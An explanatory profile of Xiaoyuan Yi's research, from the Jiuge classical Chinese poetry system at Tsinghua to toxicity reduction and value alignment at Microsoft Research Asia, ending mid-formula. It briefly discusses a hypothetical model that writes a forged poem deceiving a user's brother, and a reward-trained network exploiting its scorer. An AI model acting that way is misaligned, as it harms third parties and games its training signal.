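# Xiaoyuan Yi: from Chinese poetry generation at Tsinghua to value alignment at Microsoft Research Asia

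## Yi's career in outline and the ideas behind the work

Xiaoyuan Yi (矣晓沅) is a computer scientist at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing who works on natural language generation, the production of text by computer models. At Tsinghua University, also in Beijing, Yi led the work on Jiuge (九歌), an online system that composes classical Chinese poems together with a user. At Microsoft, Yi first studied the harms of generated text and then value alignment, which means making an AI system's behaviour conform to human values, not just making it follow instructions or please users.

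Yi earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Tsinghua in 2016 and a doctorate in the same department in 2021, according to Microsoft Research's staff profile, *Xiaoyuan Yi*. On *Jiuge*, a page of Yi's own website, Yi reports leading the poetry project from 2016 to 2021, throughout the doctorate. Yi then moved to Microsoft. The website's *Publications* page lists six papers for 2022, all written with Xing Xie, the head of Yi's group at Microsoft.

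Yi worked on other problems before poetry. *My Research Reflections 2025 Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025), an unsigned essay whose account of its author's career matches Yi's, mentions undergraduate work on Chinese word segmentation, the task of finding where each word ends in text written without spaces. The oldest paper on Yi's list, from 2016 with Boya Wu as first author, is about inferring the emotions of people who talk to their phones.

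Microsoft's own pages give Yi two different titles. The staff profile has "Researcher". "Senior Researcher" appears in the speaker list of Microsoft Research's *2024 MSR Asia TAB Workshop* (2024), a meeting in Beijing that November, and in the team list of Microsoft Research's *Shaping the Future with Societal AI*, an article on the laboratory's 2024 programme for visiting scholars. The profile looks older, since it lists Yi's interests as responsible generation, creative generation and writing assistance, and omits value alignment, the subject of most of Yi's papers since 2023. Senior Researcher is the better-supported title, though the dated evidence for it stops in 2024. Newer evidence suggests that Yi still works at the laboratory. *Group*, Yi's list of interns, includes one who left in January 2026 and a current intern who is a doctoral student in a joint programme of Microsoft Research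 Asia and a Chinese university.

### The two research groups

Tsinghua's natural language processing group dates from the 1970s, when Changning Huang led its research on Chinese information processing. Maosong Sun is now its principal investigator. The group's research ranges from core problems of computational linguistics to social computing, according to *Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Tsinghua University*, a page on the website of WantWords, a dictionary tool the group maintains. Sun's own work covers word segmentation, machine translation, knowledge graphs and poetry generation. In 2008 he founded a laboratory at Tsinghua to join language processing with the humanities and social sciences, which helps explain how classical verse became a doctoral subject in a computer science department. According to Academia Europaea's *Maosong Sun*, Jiuge dates from 2015 and Sun directed it,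 so the project may have been under way for a year when Yi took the lead.

Xing Xie joined Microsoft Research Asia in July 2001 and is now one of its assistant managing directors, working on data mining, social computing and responsible AI (Microsoft Research, *Xing Xie*). The subject of Xie's Social Computing group has changed, as two descriptions from different periods on its web page show (Microsoft Research, *Social Computing (Asia)*, 2015). In the older description, the group studies people's behaviour on online platforms, and its main topics are user modelling, recommendation systems and the mining of location and network data. The current description lists value alignment, AI safety, the evaluation of large models, copyright protection and computational sociology.

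Yi's early papers at Microsoft partly belong to the older programme. Of the six from 2022, one is on detecting clickbait and another is on generating small talk for a recommendation system. Three of the six have both Maosong Sun and Xie as co-authors, so Yi's tie to Tsinghua continued after the degree. Jing Yao, the first author of several of the later papers on values, joined the group in July 2022 with interests including recommendation and information retrieval.

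### How a network writes a line of verse

The titles of Yi's Tsinghua papers include an encoder-decoder in 2017, reinforcement learning in 2018, and a latent space in 2020. All three techniques build on how a neural network writes text, one token at a time. A token is a small unit of text, a word or part of a word in English and often a single character in Chinese.

Suppose a user asks for a line about the autumn moon, and the program has so far written "The moon rises over the". The network, a long chain of arithmetic with a great many adjustable numbers (its weights), takes those words as input and gives every token it knows a probability of coming next. Say "empty" gets 0.38 and "bright" 0.25, while thousands of other tokens share the remaining 0.37. The program draws one token according to these odds, adds it to the line and runs the network again on the longer text, until a token comes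 up that marks the end. The probability of a whole line y is the product of the steps:

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × …

The weights come from training on existing text. A training program feeds the network the beginning of a real line, looks up the probability the network gave to the real next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. Over millions of lines, the network learns grammar, common images and, with enough verse, metre.

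That formula leaves out the user's request. An **encoder-decoder** includes it by using two networks. The encoder reads the input, here "autumn moon", and turns it into lists of numbers. The decoder still generates the line token by token, but it also uses those numbers at each step, so every factor in the product becomes p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x), where x is the input. For the next line of the poem, the input can be the line just finished. The same design works for translation, with the encoder reading one language and the decoder generating another. Most of today's large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text, have no separate encoder and treat the request and answer as one continuous text.

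A **latent variable** is an unobserved quantity that a model infers and uses to explain or steer its output. Suppose the latent variable z in the moon poem is its mood, which is either homesick or cheerful. Before any words are written, "homesick" has probability 0.7 and "cheerful" 0.3. The probability that "empty" follows "over the" is 0.5 in a homesick poem and 0.1 in a cheerful one. Averaged over the moods, it is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38, the figure above. The model can also infer the mood from the words. Once "empty" appears, the probability that the mood is homesick rises from 0.7 to 0.35 / 0.38, or about 0.92. A user who wants a cheerful poem can fix z at "cheerful", which shifts the probabilities of all later words together.

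In real systems z is usually a list of dozens or hundreds of numbers without ready-made names. One common way to learn it is the variational autoencoder. During training a second network q reads the finished line and guesses z, and the writing network tries to reproduce the line from that guess. Training maximises

E[log p(y | z)] − KL(q(z | y) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is high when the line is easy to reproduce from the guessed z. The second measures the distance between two probability distributions, and penalises guesses that are far from what was likely before anyone saw the line. A well-known weakness of the method is that a decoder that already predicts well from the preceding words can learn to ignore z, so that changing z no longer changes the mood.

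The methods so far train the network to imitate. In **reinforcement learning**, the network produces a complete line, a scorer gives it a single score, called the reward, and the training program makes high-scoring lines more probable. Suppose "The moon rises over the empty river" scores 0.9, "The moon rises over the the moon" scores 0.3, and the average is 0.6. The program then changes the weights in proportion to each line's difference from the average, +0.3 for the good line and −0.3 for the bad one. The network needs no correct line to copy, and the scorer can measure properties of the whole line, such as coherence, that can't be judged one word at a time. The drawback is that the network learns whatever the scorer measures, so if lines containing "empty" get higher scores, the network will overuse the word.

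### Instructions, preferences and values

Reinforcement learning is also a standard way of aligning large language models. People compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns to predict which one they will choose, and its prediction serves as the reward. This leaves open what the reward should represent. Yi (2025) opened *Value Compass Leaderboard*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, by asking what people are aligning a model with. Yi distinguished following a user's instructions, satisfying people's preferences among answers, and acting on human values.

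The three targets agree on most requests, such as a plain request for a moon poem. But suppose the user writes, "Give me a poem about the moon over the river in my late grandfather's voice, saying he wanted me to have the house. I'll tell my brother I found it in a drawer." A model aligned only with instructions writes the poem as requested. A model aligned with the user's preferences writes a warmer, more convincing one, because the user would prefer it. Neither target accounts for the brother, who is not in the conversation and stands to lose by the deception. A model that puts honesty and fairness above pleasing the user would refuse the forgery, and might offer a poem about the grandfather in the user's own name.

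The line between preferences and values is less sharp in practice. Companies can tell their raters to mark down harmful answers, and a model trained on those ratings may well refuse the forged poem too. Yi's case for values concerns situations that nobody has rated. Yi argued in the talk that following instructions and satisfying preferences are good but not enough, because larger models bring risks that no one has foreseen, whereas values underlie many actions and provide a basis for judging them as good or bad. The argument also assumes that a model that has absorbed a value in familiar cases will apply it in unfamiliar ones, which only experiments can settle. The Societal AI team at Microsoft Research Asia, which works with social scientists to study AI's effects on society, also treats alignment with values as the goal. Microsoft Research names three difficulties: defining abstract values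 concretely enough to measure, regulating a model's behaviour by them, and checking that the result matches genuine human values.

In the talk, Yi made the idea technical by treating values as a latent variable, an approach that comes from text generation. A model's priorities would show in its answers, as a poem's mood shows in its choice of words, and anyone who could infer those priorities from some answers could predict others, including dangerous ones. Yi also recognised that a test may measure what a model knows about values instead of the values that drive its behaviour.

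### Two psychological theories of values

A latent variable must have dimensions. Yi looks to social science for the dimensions of values, because researchers there describe a culture or person by how much weight that culture or person gives each value in a fixed set.

Shalom Schwartz, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published the **theory of basic human values** in 1992. He defines values as broad goals that guide a person's life and lists ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). In his account, people everywhere recognise all ten but rank them differently. The values form a circle, in which neighbours such as conformity and tradition are compatible and opposites such as power and universalism conflict. In the forged-poem case, the user's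 wish to control the house falls under power, and honesty towards a brother falls under benevolence. Schwartz built two main questionnaires. The Schwartz Value Survey lists several dozen goals and asks people to rate each "as a guiding principle in my life", from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes people in a sentence or two, for example someone who thinks it important to be rich, and asks respondents to rate on a six-point scale how much they resemble each one. Some respondents give high marks to everything, so researchers subtract each person's average over all the items to show that person's priorities. Someone who averages 4.5, with 5.5 for benevolence and 3 for power, gets adjusted scores of +1 and −1.5. In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues divided the circle into 19 values.

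**Moral foundations theory**, which Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed from 2004 on, is about what makes people call an act wrong, a narrower subject than Schwartz's, which is what people want from life, including pleasure and success. It names five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The forged poem is unfair because it cheats the brother, and disloyal because it betrays a member of the family; some people would also feel that using a dead man's voice violates something sacred. The standard Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 scored items, six for each foundation. In half of them, people rate how relevant something is to judging right and wrong, such as whether someone suffered emotionally. In the other half, they rate how much they agree with moral statements. Each foundation's score is the average of its items, and a person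 can score high on all five because the theory doesn't make them compete as Schwartz's values do. In American samples, liberals put most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weight the five more evenly. The five-part structure has held up less well in some other countries, and a revised questionnaire from 2023 splits fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that rewards should match contributions.

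## The Jiuge poetry system at Tsinghua, 2016 to 2021

A classical Chinese quatrain (*jueju*) has four lines of five or seven characters each. Traditional prosody sorts characters into two tone classes, level and oblique, and prescribes which class goes where. The second and fourth lines must rhyme, and the first may join them. Wang Zhihuan's "Climbing Stork Tower", a famous poem of the Tang dynasty, meets the rules as follows, with L for a level tone and O for an oblique one:

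| Line | Tones | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 白日依山尽 (bái rì yī shān jìn) | O O L L O | The white sun sinks behind the hills |
| 黄河入海流 (huáng hé rù hǎi liú) | L L O O L | The Yellow River flows into the sea |
| 欲穷千里目 (yù qióng qiān lǐ mù) | O L L O O | To see a thousand miles further |
| 更上一层楼 (gèng shàng yī céng lóu) | O O O L L | Climb one more storey |

The second line reverses the tones of the first at every position. The fourth reverses the third except at the first character, where the rules allow either tone. *Liú* rhymes with *lóu*. A poet who replaced "hills" (*shān*, level) with "moon" (*yuè*, oblique) would break the pattern and have to rework the line. The poem also keeps to one theme, since the first two lines describe a view and the last two express the wish to see more of it.

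In *Chinese Poetry Generation with a Salient-Clue Mechanism*, Yi, Li and Sun (2018) considered form the easier part of the problem because a program can check length, tone and rhyme against a table. They thought that the neural networks of the time could also write a well-formed line and link it sensibly to the line before. Keeping the whole poem to one theme was still unsolved. Given the topic "Yangzhou City", one of their earlier models put a moon in the first line and a sunset in the fourth.

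That model was an encoder-decoder with attention, a mechanism that gives each input character a weight at every step of writing. Yi and colleagues examined the weights as the model wrote fourth lines and found that more than 70% of the three largest fell on the third line, so the opening had little influence on the ending. The main alternative compressed all the earlier lines into one list of numbers, which mixed the important words with filler.

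### The working memory model

In *Chinese Poetry Generation with a Working Memory Model* (2018), Yi, Sun and colleagues based their remedy on working memory, the term in cognitive psychology for the small store of information a person keeps in mind while thinking. They gave the network three memories made up of slots. The topic memory has one slot for each of up to four keywords and stays fixed throughout the poem. The local memory contains every character of the previous line. The history memory has four slots for important characters from lines before that.

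Before each new character, the network gives every slot a weight and takes the weighted average:

αₖ = softmaxₖ(bᵀσ(Mₖ, q)),  o = Σₖ αₖMₖ

Mₖ is the content of slot k, and q describes the state of the decoder and what the poem already contains. The layer σ and the weights b come from training, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The average o then helps determine the next character. In one poem on "willow" and "missing you", the slot for "missing you" got a high weight just before the network produced "letter", which fits because separated lovers in old China wrote to each other. "Willow" got little weight before "red", since willows are green.

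The history memory changes after each line. The program takes the characters of the line before the one just finished and assigns each of them to a slot:

Mₖ ← (1 − βₖ)Mₖ + βₖh

where h stands for the character, and β is 1 for the slot with the highest writing score and 0 for all the others. The character thus replaces whatever the slot contained. One extra slot serves as a bin, whose contents play no part in later reading. Choosing a single winner has no useful gradient for training, so during training Yi and colleagues used βₖ = tanh(γ(αₖ − max α)) + 1 with a large γ. That gives exactly 1 for the winner and nearly 0 for the rest.

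The model also has a topic trace, which counts how often the network has drawn on each keyword, so that an unused one can still appear later. A "genre embedding" gives the network the required tone or rhyme class at each position and the number of characters left in the line. This lets one network write quatrains, *ci* (lyrics composed to set tune patterns) and modern song lyrics in a classical style.

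Sixteen experts, who were literature students or members of a poetry association, rated the results from 1 to 5. For quatrains the competitors were three earlier neural systems, called Planning, iPoet and FCPG. For *ci* there was one published system, and for song lyrics Yi and colleagues built a standard encoder-decoder. The scores for coherence were:

| Form | Best competitor | Working memory | Human poets |
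|---|---|---|---|
| Quatrains | 2.27 | 3.55 | 3.59 |
| *Ci* | 2.78 | 3.77 | 4.13 |
| Song lyrics | 1.81 | 2.46 | 3.41 |

On quatrains the model also nearly matched the human poems in relevance to the keywords, scoring 3.77 against 3.78, while the best competitor scored 2.65. Its poems expressed more than 70% of the keywords, compared with 28% for iPoet. The near-tie calls for some caution because the human quatrains were poems that happened to contain the keywords, and the experts rated them only about 3.6 out of 5. The model fell further behind the human texts in longer forms, where a *ci* could run to 25 lines, and in song lyrics, for which the corpus held only 1,079 texts.

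Yi and colleagues tested the parts separately, using two automatic measures, to see how much of the gain came from the memory. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real poems better, was 138 for iPoet, 127 with the memory alone and 87 once they added the genre embedding. Most of that improvement therefore came from giving the network the form in advance. BLEU, which measures overlap with a real poem on the same keywords, rose from 0.425 to 1.019 with the memory alone and to 1.315 with the full model. The memory helped with content, but the comparison with older systems somewhat overstates its effect.

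### Two generators that learn from each other

The working memory model still learned by predicting the next character of existing poems. In *Automatic Poetry Generation with Mutual Reinforcement Learning*, Yi, Sun and colleagues (2018) argued that this training favours stock phrases and has little to do with the standards people use to judge poetry. They therefore turned four of those standards into automatic rewards.

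The fluency reward uses a language model's probability P(L) for each line L. It averages exp(−r) over the lines, with r = max(|P(L) − μ| − 0.5σ, 0), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the training poems. A line loses reward for being too improbable, which suggests bad grammar, and also for being too probable, which suggests cliché. Coherence is the average over the later lines of

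log P(Lᵢ | L₁ … Lᵢ₋₁) − λ log P(Lᵢ),

which is high when the earlier lines make a line more likely than it would be anywhere else. For meaning, a network estimates the average TF-IDF of the words, a standard measure that is low for words found in every text. This discourages fillers such as "don't know" and "no one", which the basic model overused. The last reward comes from a classifier that sorts poems into machine-made (1), ordinary human (2) and masterpiece (3). A poem with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three classes gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7. After rescaling, the weights in the total are 0.25 for fluency, 0.31 for coherence, 0.14 for meaning and 0.30 for overall quality. Training on rewards alone made the network lose the topic, so the final objective gives them 70% of the weight and leaves 30% for ordinary imitation.

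The "mutual" part has two generators training side by side, with different starting points. Both write a poem on the same keywords. If one poem beats the other by more than 10% in total reward and is better on all four counts, the losing generator learns from the winning poem in place of its own. There is also a slower exchange. When the average reward of generator 2 over its history exceeds that of generator 1 by more than 0.1%, generator 1 trains on

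L(θ₁) + KL(P₂ ‖ P₁),

its normal loss plus the distance between the two generators' distributions, which pulls its habits of writing towards those of the better one. The roles can switch. In the published run the generator that began behind caught up and overtook the other, and both finished with higher rewards than generators trained separately.

Twelve experts rated 320 quatrains, 80 each from the new model, the same network without reinforcement learning, human poets, and Mem, a 2017 system with a store of human poems, which was then the state of the art. The new model scored 3.81 for coherence, against 2.88 for Mem and 4.11 for human poets. For overall quality, the scores were 3.60, 2.68 and 3.97. The new model's fluency score came within 0.09 of the human score. The gap with human poets was widest for meaning, at 3.68 against 4.16, and word rarity is a crude proxy for meaning.

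These ratings support the method as a whole, but they don't show that two generators are better than one, because the experts never saw poems from a single generator trained on the same rewards. The evidence for that claim is the total automatic score, which rose from 0.282 for the basic model to 0.321 with one generator trained on the rewards and 0.369 with two. However, the models were trained to raise that same score. Human poems scored 0.649. Yi and colleagues also didn't compare this model with the working memory model, so it is unclear which wrote better quatrains.

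### Coherence by selection, variety by design

The salient-clue model and MixPoet dealt with coherence and variety more directly. In the salient-clue model, Yi and colleagues kept only the two or three most important characters of each finished line, chosen by attention weight and TF-IDF, and used them to guide the rest of the poem. Experts rated its five-character quatrains 3.85 for coherence, against 3.31 for the best baseline and 3.90 for human poets. For seven-character quatrains the gap was wider, with 3.86 for the model and 4.33 for human poets. *MixPoet* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2020) addressed models' tendency to give the same poem for the same keyword. It divided a latent variable into two parts, one for the poet's life (military, rural or other) and one for the times (prosperous or troubled), giving six combinations. Few poems carry such labels, so the model also had to infer them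 for unlabelled poems. With "military", the same keyword gave a confident war poem in prosperous times and a desolate one in troubled times. Poems on the same keyword overlapped by 3.73%, against 38.2% for an earlier latent-variable model, and experts rated overall quality at 3.98, against 3.55 for the mutual reinforcement model and 4.25 for human poets. Controlling the combination lowered relevance to the keyword, from 3.39 when the model picked the combination to an average of 2.92 across all six. Yi and colleagues also found that the earlier rewards, by pushing up TF-IDF, could bring in unexpected words that strayed from the topic.

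### Jiuge as a writing partner

In 2019 Zhipeng Guo, Yi and seven colleagues described the online system in a conference paper also titled *Jiuge*. They held that machines should assist poets rather than replace them, because machines handle emotion and imagery poorly. Jiuge therefore returns a draft for the user to change, while other systems at the time took a few keywords and returned a finished poem.

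The user enters keywords, a passage of text or a picture, then chooses one of more than twenty forms and, for quatrains, one of ten styles. The program picks the most important words from a text, or takes the names of the objects that an image recogniser finds in a picture. The word "airplane" would be useless to a network trained on classical verse, so the program uses a graph of related concepts, built from Wikipedia, to replace it with a word such as "fly". If there are still too few keywords, the program adds words that often appear with them in poems.

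The working memory model then drafts the poem line by line. It uses beam search, which keeps several of the most probable versions of a line as it builds them, to produce a list of candidates. A checker removes those with the wrong length, tones or rhyme. The system ranks the rest using the fluency, coherence and meaning rewards from the reinforcement learning work, because the most probable line is often bland. The top-ranked line becomes the context for the next line.

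The user can now change one word at a time, in one of three modes. Suppose the draft were Wang's poem and the user replaced "river" in the second line. In static mode, nothing else changes, but the program warns the user if the new word breaks the tone pattern. In local mode, it rewrites the rest of the second line. In global mode, it rewrites everything after the new word. The program also suggests up to ten words for each position and shows human poems similar to the draft, which should help beginners.

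The paper includes a worked example, in which a user starts with "desert" and "cavalry" and finishes a poem after four revisions, but no evaluation of the system. The expert ratings above are for the separate models, and nobody in those studies revised a poem. The paper therefore doesn't test whether people write better verse or learn more about poetry with Jiuge, though the team was collecting usage records for later work.

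Yi had a large part in Jiuge but shared the work with others. Yi's slides for the talk *九歌*, whose latest dated event is from May 2018, list the team under Sun as the doctoral students Cheng Yang and Huimin Chen, the master's students Guo, Jiannan Liang and Yi, and three undergraduates. The 2019 paper credits Guo and Yi as equal contributors. Yi was first author of the work behind the drafting and the ranking, while Yang led the work on styles and Liang led the work on finding similar poems. Yi describes their own role as "project leader", which fits this record if it means the student who led the project under Sun.

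### Launch, prizes and the television contest

According to Yi's slides, the test version dates from April 2017 and the public launch from 10 September 2017. The slides report one million visits since the launch. Yi's undated web page *Jiuge* reports tens of millions of uses, from more than a hundred countries and regions. Both figures come from Yi, and visits and uses are different units. The page also lists three prizes from the China National Conference on Computational Linguistics (best demonstration in 2017 and 2019, and best paper in 2018) and an innovation award from Tencent.

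In August 2017 Jiuge competed with three contemporary poets on *Jizhi Guoren*, a science programme on the state broadcaster CCTV. According to the slides, the episode had about ten million online views. By Yi's account, Jiuge passed a Turing test judged by the studio audience, who failed to tell its poems from the poets'.

This is weak evidence that the poems were good. The test measures whether people can tell who wrote a poem, and a competent but empty quatrain can pass it. Classical verse is terse and allusive, so listeners often supply connections that the text lacks, and a general audience has little practice in noticing when symbols clash.

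Expert ratings, even from small panels, are better evidence than applause, as an earlier contest shows. In *Inside the mind of a machine*, Zhang (2017) reported for China Daily on a poetry relay in Shanghai that March, in which Jiuge and two poets took turns, starting each line with the last character of the previous one. After a poet offered a difficult line about bridges, old alleys and the new moon, Jiuge took about three seconds to produce a line about a rising moon, lofty towers and the North Star, and the audience applauded. The judge objected that the image contradicted itself, because the moon stands for purity and modesty and the North Star for imperial authority. Yi agreed, and told Zhang that Jiuge could reproduce the wordplay and style of the old poets but could not understand subtle emotions or the logic that gives poetry its charm.

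### Strict forms after large language models

These models are now outdated. The salient-clue network had about 13.6 million weights, wrote a poem in under two seconds on an ordinary processor, and needed a special component for each weakness its designers had found. In 2019 another group showed that a plain GPT network, the design behind many of today's language models, could write good classical poems without such components.

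Large language models now write fluent verse easily, but strict form is still hard for them. *PoeTone* (Qu, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested 18 models on writing *ci* in 20 tune patterns and on six themes. Its form score gives 40% of the weight to the number and length of lines, 30% to tones and 30% to rhyme. ERNIE 4.5 Turbo, from the Chinese company Baidu, did best with 82.4%, ahead of GPT-4o with 78.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 78.2%. The best open model, Qwen3-32B, reached 68.6%. The test gives partial credit, so a *ci* with one line too long can still score well, though it is faulty by traditional standards. A correct poem can also lose marks, because the test takes tones from modern Mandarin, in which some characters have changed tone class. For example, the 白 and 一 in Wang's quatrain are oblique in classical verse but level today.

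Explaining the rules didn't reliably help. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with a bare request, 73.7% when the prompt included the rules, and 71.1% when it had to write out the rules itself before composing. The models often wrote out the rules correctly and then broke them. Jiuge had avoided this problem by leaving the rules to a separate checker.

On expression, two language models gave GPT-4o's poems 4.72 out of 5 for fluency and 4.26 for coherence, but GPT-4o was one of the two judges. Five well-educated native speakers gave lower scores, 3.20 for artistic merit and 3.50 overall, even though they saw only each model's five best poems. Qu and colleagues suspect a trade-off between form and expression, because Qwen3-32B had the best form among the open models and nearly the worst human ratings. The evidence for this is weak, because GPT-4o and ERNIE led the six rated models in both form and expression.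 The study did not test Jiuge, and all 18 models it did test date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Qu and colleagues also tried to teach models the rules through training. They had three open models write several poems per request, kept the poem with the best form score, and trained each model on its own best-scoring poems. The largest gain was 5.9 percentage points, which raised the small model Qwen3-8B to 70.4% when it had one example to follow. When it had to reason about the rules first, its score dropped by 3.1 points.

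## From harmful text to human values at Microsoft, 2021 to 2023

Yi changed subject twice after leaving Tsinghua, for reasons given in the unsigned 2025 essay whose author's career matches Yi's. The first change began when Yi was asked at Microsoft to connect text generation with responsible AI, the field that deals with privacy, fairness, transparency and similar concerns. Yi called the resulting work Ethical NLG (natural language generation). According to the essay, it produced seven papers on toxicity, bias, diversity and misinformation in a year and a half, as well as a demonstration system called IncluWriter.

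The essay doesn't say which seven papers these were. Yi's *Publications* page includes two from 2022 on making generated text more varied, both written with Maosong Sun. They continue MixPoet's work on the same problem in poetry, so "diversity" probably meant variety of wording at least as much as fair treatment of different groups. The page lists no paper named after IncluWriter.

*Responsible AI Research at Microsoft Research Asia* (Xie, October 2022) presented Ethical NLG as one of the laboratory's four research directions, beside privacy, explanation and robustness. The slides showed how GPT-2, a language model from 2019, completed sentences about different people. It described a woman as a nurse or a housekeeper and a black person as a criminal. Xie also cited earlier measurements showing that as models grew, toxicity persisted and stereotyping increased, so there was no reason to expect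 larger models alone to solve the problem. He wanted a method that reduced several harms at once, could take in new moral rules later, kept the text fluent and needed little computation.

### Reducing toxicity and bias together

Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022) proposed such a method, UDDIA, in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*. First author Zonghan Yang, a Tsinghua student, did the work as an intern at Microsoft. Yi was one of two corresponding authors.

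Toxicity is a property of a text, such as an insult. Social bias is a difference between texts, for example when a model gives men better jobs than women. Yang and colleagues treated both as a link between the next token x and an attribute a, which can be the gender in the prompt or the toxicity of the text. They measured the link by mutual information, which is zero when the token gives no clue to the attribute:

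I(x; a) = Σₐ Σₓ p(x) p(a | x) log [p(a | x) / p(a)]

They proved that reducing this quantity is equivalent to reducing

α KL(p(x | a = 0) ‖ p(x)) + (1 − α) KL(p(x | a = 1) ‖ p(x)),

where KL is again the distance between two distributions. The p(x) with the lowest total is a mixture of the two conditional distributions, with weights α and 1 − α. Suppose "nurse" has probability 0.02 in sentences about men and 0.10 in sentences about women. Equal weights pull both figures towards 0.06. For toxicity, the toxic distribution gets a weight near zero, so the target is almost entirely the non-toxic one. The same formula therefore covers both harms, and the program adds up the losses for all the attributes. The addition assumes that the attributes are independent, which Yang and colleagues acknowledged is not true of real text.

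The program also needs p(a | x), the probability of the attribute given the token. For toxicity, Yang and colleagues used a classifier from an earlier system. They had none for gender, so they collected gendered words, found the main direction that the words' vectors share, and measured how closely each token's vector aligns with it. A further term lowers a token's probability more when the token is much more toxic than the words before it.

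UDDIA works while the model generates text and needs no training text. It adjusts only the "bias terms", constants that the network's layers add to their results (unrelated to social bias). To reduce gender bias, it adjusts them only at tokens where the gap between the groups passes a threshold. To reduce toxicity, it adjusts them at every token, starting with the upper half of the layers. If the finished passage's perplexity is too high, the program generates it again with fewer layers adjusted. If no attempt is fluent enough, it keeps the most fluent one.

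For the joint test, Yang and colleagues took 175 prompts mentioning a man or a woman from a public collection used to test toxicity, and made a second version of each with the gender swapped. The table shows the chance of a toxic continuation, according to Google's Perspective classifier, and the gaps between the male and female versions. Regard measures how favourably a text presents a person. Lower is better in every column.

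| Method | Toxic | Perplexity | Regard gap | Toxicity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unchanged | 71.4% | 24.6 | 0.81 | 20.6 |
| DExperts, an earlier detoxifier | 19.7% | 30.8 | 0.87 | 20.0 |
| UDDIA, toxicity only | 28.3% | 22.8 | 1.14 | 24.6 |
| UDDIA, gender bias only | 40.0% | 22.7 | 0.56 | 30.9 |
| UDDIA, both | 10.0% | 22.7 | 0.24 | 15.4 |

Treating toxicity alone widened both gender gaps, and treating gender bias alone widened the toxicity gap. This is good evidence for treating the two together, though it comes from a small set of prompts. DExperts, the best earlier detoxifier in the test, hardly changed either gap, so detoxifying doesn't always make bias much worse. Trigger, an older debiasing method, matched the joint version's regard gap of 0.25 but left toxicity at 40.9%. On 10,000 milder prompts, the joint version cut the chance of toxic text from 52.0% to 6.5%, compared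 with 12.8% for DExperts.

Human raters judged only the separate versions. On five-point scales, they rated bias at 2.88, down from 3.60, and toxicity at 1.20, down from 1.66. They also found the text slightly less fluent than GPT-2's, although its perplexity in the toxicity test was better. The joint version was also slow, taking 0.70 seconds per token, about 14 times as long as the unchanged model.

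### What a list of harms leaves out

UDDIA can reduce only the harms its designers have specified, and each one needs a classifier or a list of words. The experiments covered two genders, three racial groups and toxicity as measured by Perspective. The forged poem about the grandfather's house would pass all these checks because it contains no insults or group stereotypes. Even a specified harm can remain after treatment. In one sample, the version that treats only bias avoided the stereotype by making a black person a plantation manager, which Yang and colleagues recognised as still offensive.

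UDDIA also suited the smaller models of its time. In a 2023 review, Yi and Xie cited it as an example of light adjustment and judged that such methods have a limited effect that declines as models grow. They added that even light tuning was becoming too expensive for models with tens of billions of weights or more.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The 2025 essay describes 2023 as a turning point, when many natural language processing researchers felt that their field no longer existed. It also attributes Yi's second change of subject to a broader shift, as AI went from doing specific tasks to serving general purposes and its effects spread from single applications to society as a whole. Yi expected people and AI systems to live and work together and to reshape each other's norms, so the question became how such a society could increase human well-being. Value Compass, the project on measuring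 and aligning AI values, began in mid-2023.

However, the interest in values predated ChatGPT, which seems to have made an existing question urgent. Xie had already asked how to "dynamically align AI with human values" in his October 2022 slides for Microsoft Research's *Responsible AI Workshop*, which Yi helped to organise. At the same event, Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology argued that AI researchers should not decide what those values are. She proposed keeping definitions of values outside the language model and supplying them as an input.

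### Kant's test applied to AI

Yi and Xie's review, *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models*, appeared in a Chinese computing journal in September 2023. According to its statement of contributions, Yi surveyed the literature, tested the models, developed part of the theory and wrote the text, while Xie guided and revised the work. A modified English version with the same title followed in October, with Jing Yao and Xiting Wang as additional authors (Yi, Yao and colleagues, 2023).

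Yi and Xie gave two reasons why large models need more than the old remedies. The first is emergent risks, which appear or suddenly become much worse once a model passes a certain size. The second is inverse scaling, in which some risks grow steadily as models do. Neither applies to every risk. The review cites work in which larger models made fewer factual errors and reduced bias more when prompted to.

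By then, governments and other organisations had issued more than 80 sets of AI ethics guidelines, and Yi and Xie found three faults in them. Some are too vague to guide an engineer, such as UNESCO's call to promote human rights and dignity. Others are too narrow, covering technical problems such as privacy and robustness but leaving out care, justice and freedom. Guidelines can also conflict, as when full transparency makes a system easier to attack. Their other example, that American guidance calls for weighing costs while safety costs money, is less convincing because it describes a trade-off, and any workable rule has to make some.

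To choose among the candidates, they turned to Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that one should act only on rules one could want everybody to follow. Their version for AI has two parts:

1. An AI system acts only on rules that people could want as universal laws for AI. Such a rule binds every system, holds in all circumstances and has the agreement of most people.
2. An AI system treats people as ends, never as means. One user therefore can't use it to harm or dominate another.

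Yi and Xie deliberately left out Kant's further idea that rational beings make their own laws, because they regarded AI as a tool whose rules should express the will of humans. They also thought that duty-based ethics suits machines better than people, because trained models follow instructions fairly reliably, can set feelings aside and can explain their decisions. The last point is doubtful, since a model can give a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

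They then put the test into a formula. For a candidate rule c,

π(c) = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(collapse | aⱼ, Mᵢ) × P(violation | aⱼ, Mᵢ),

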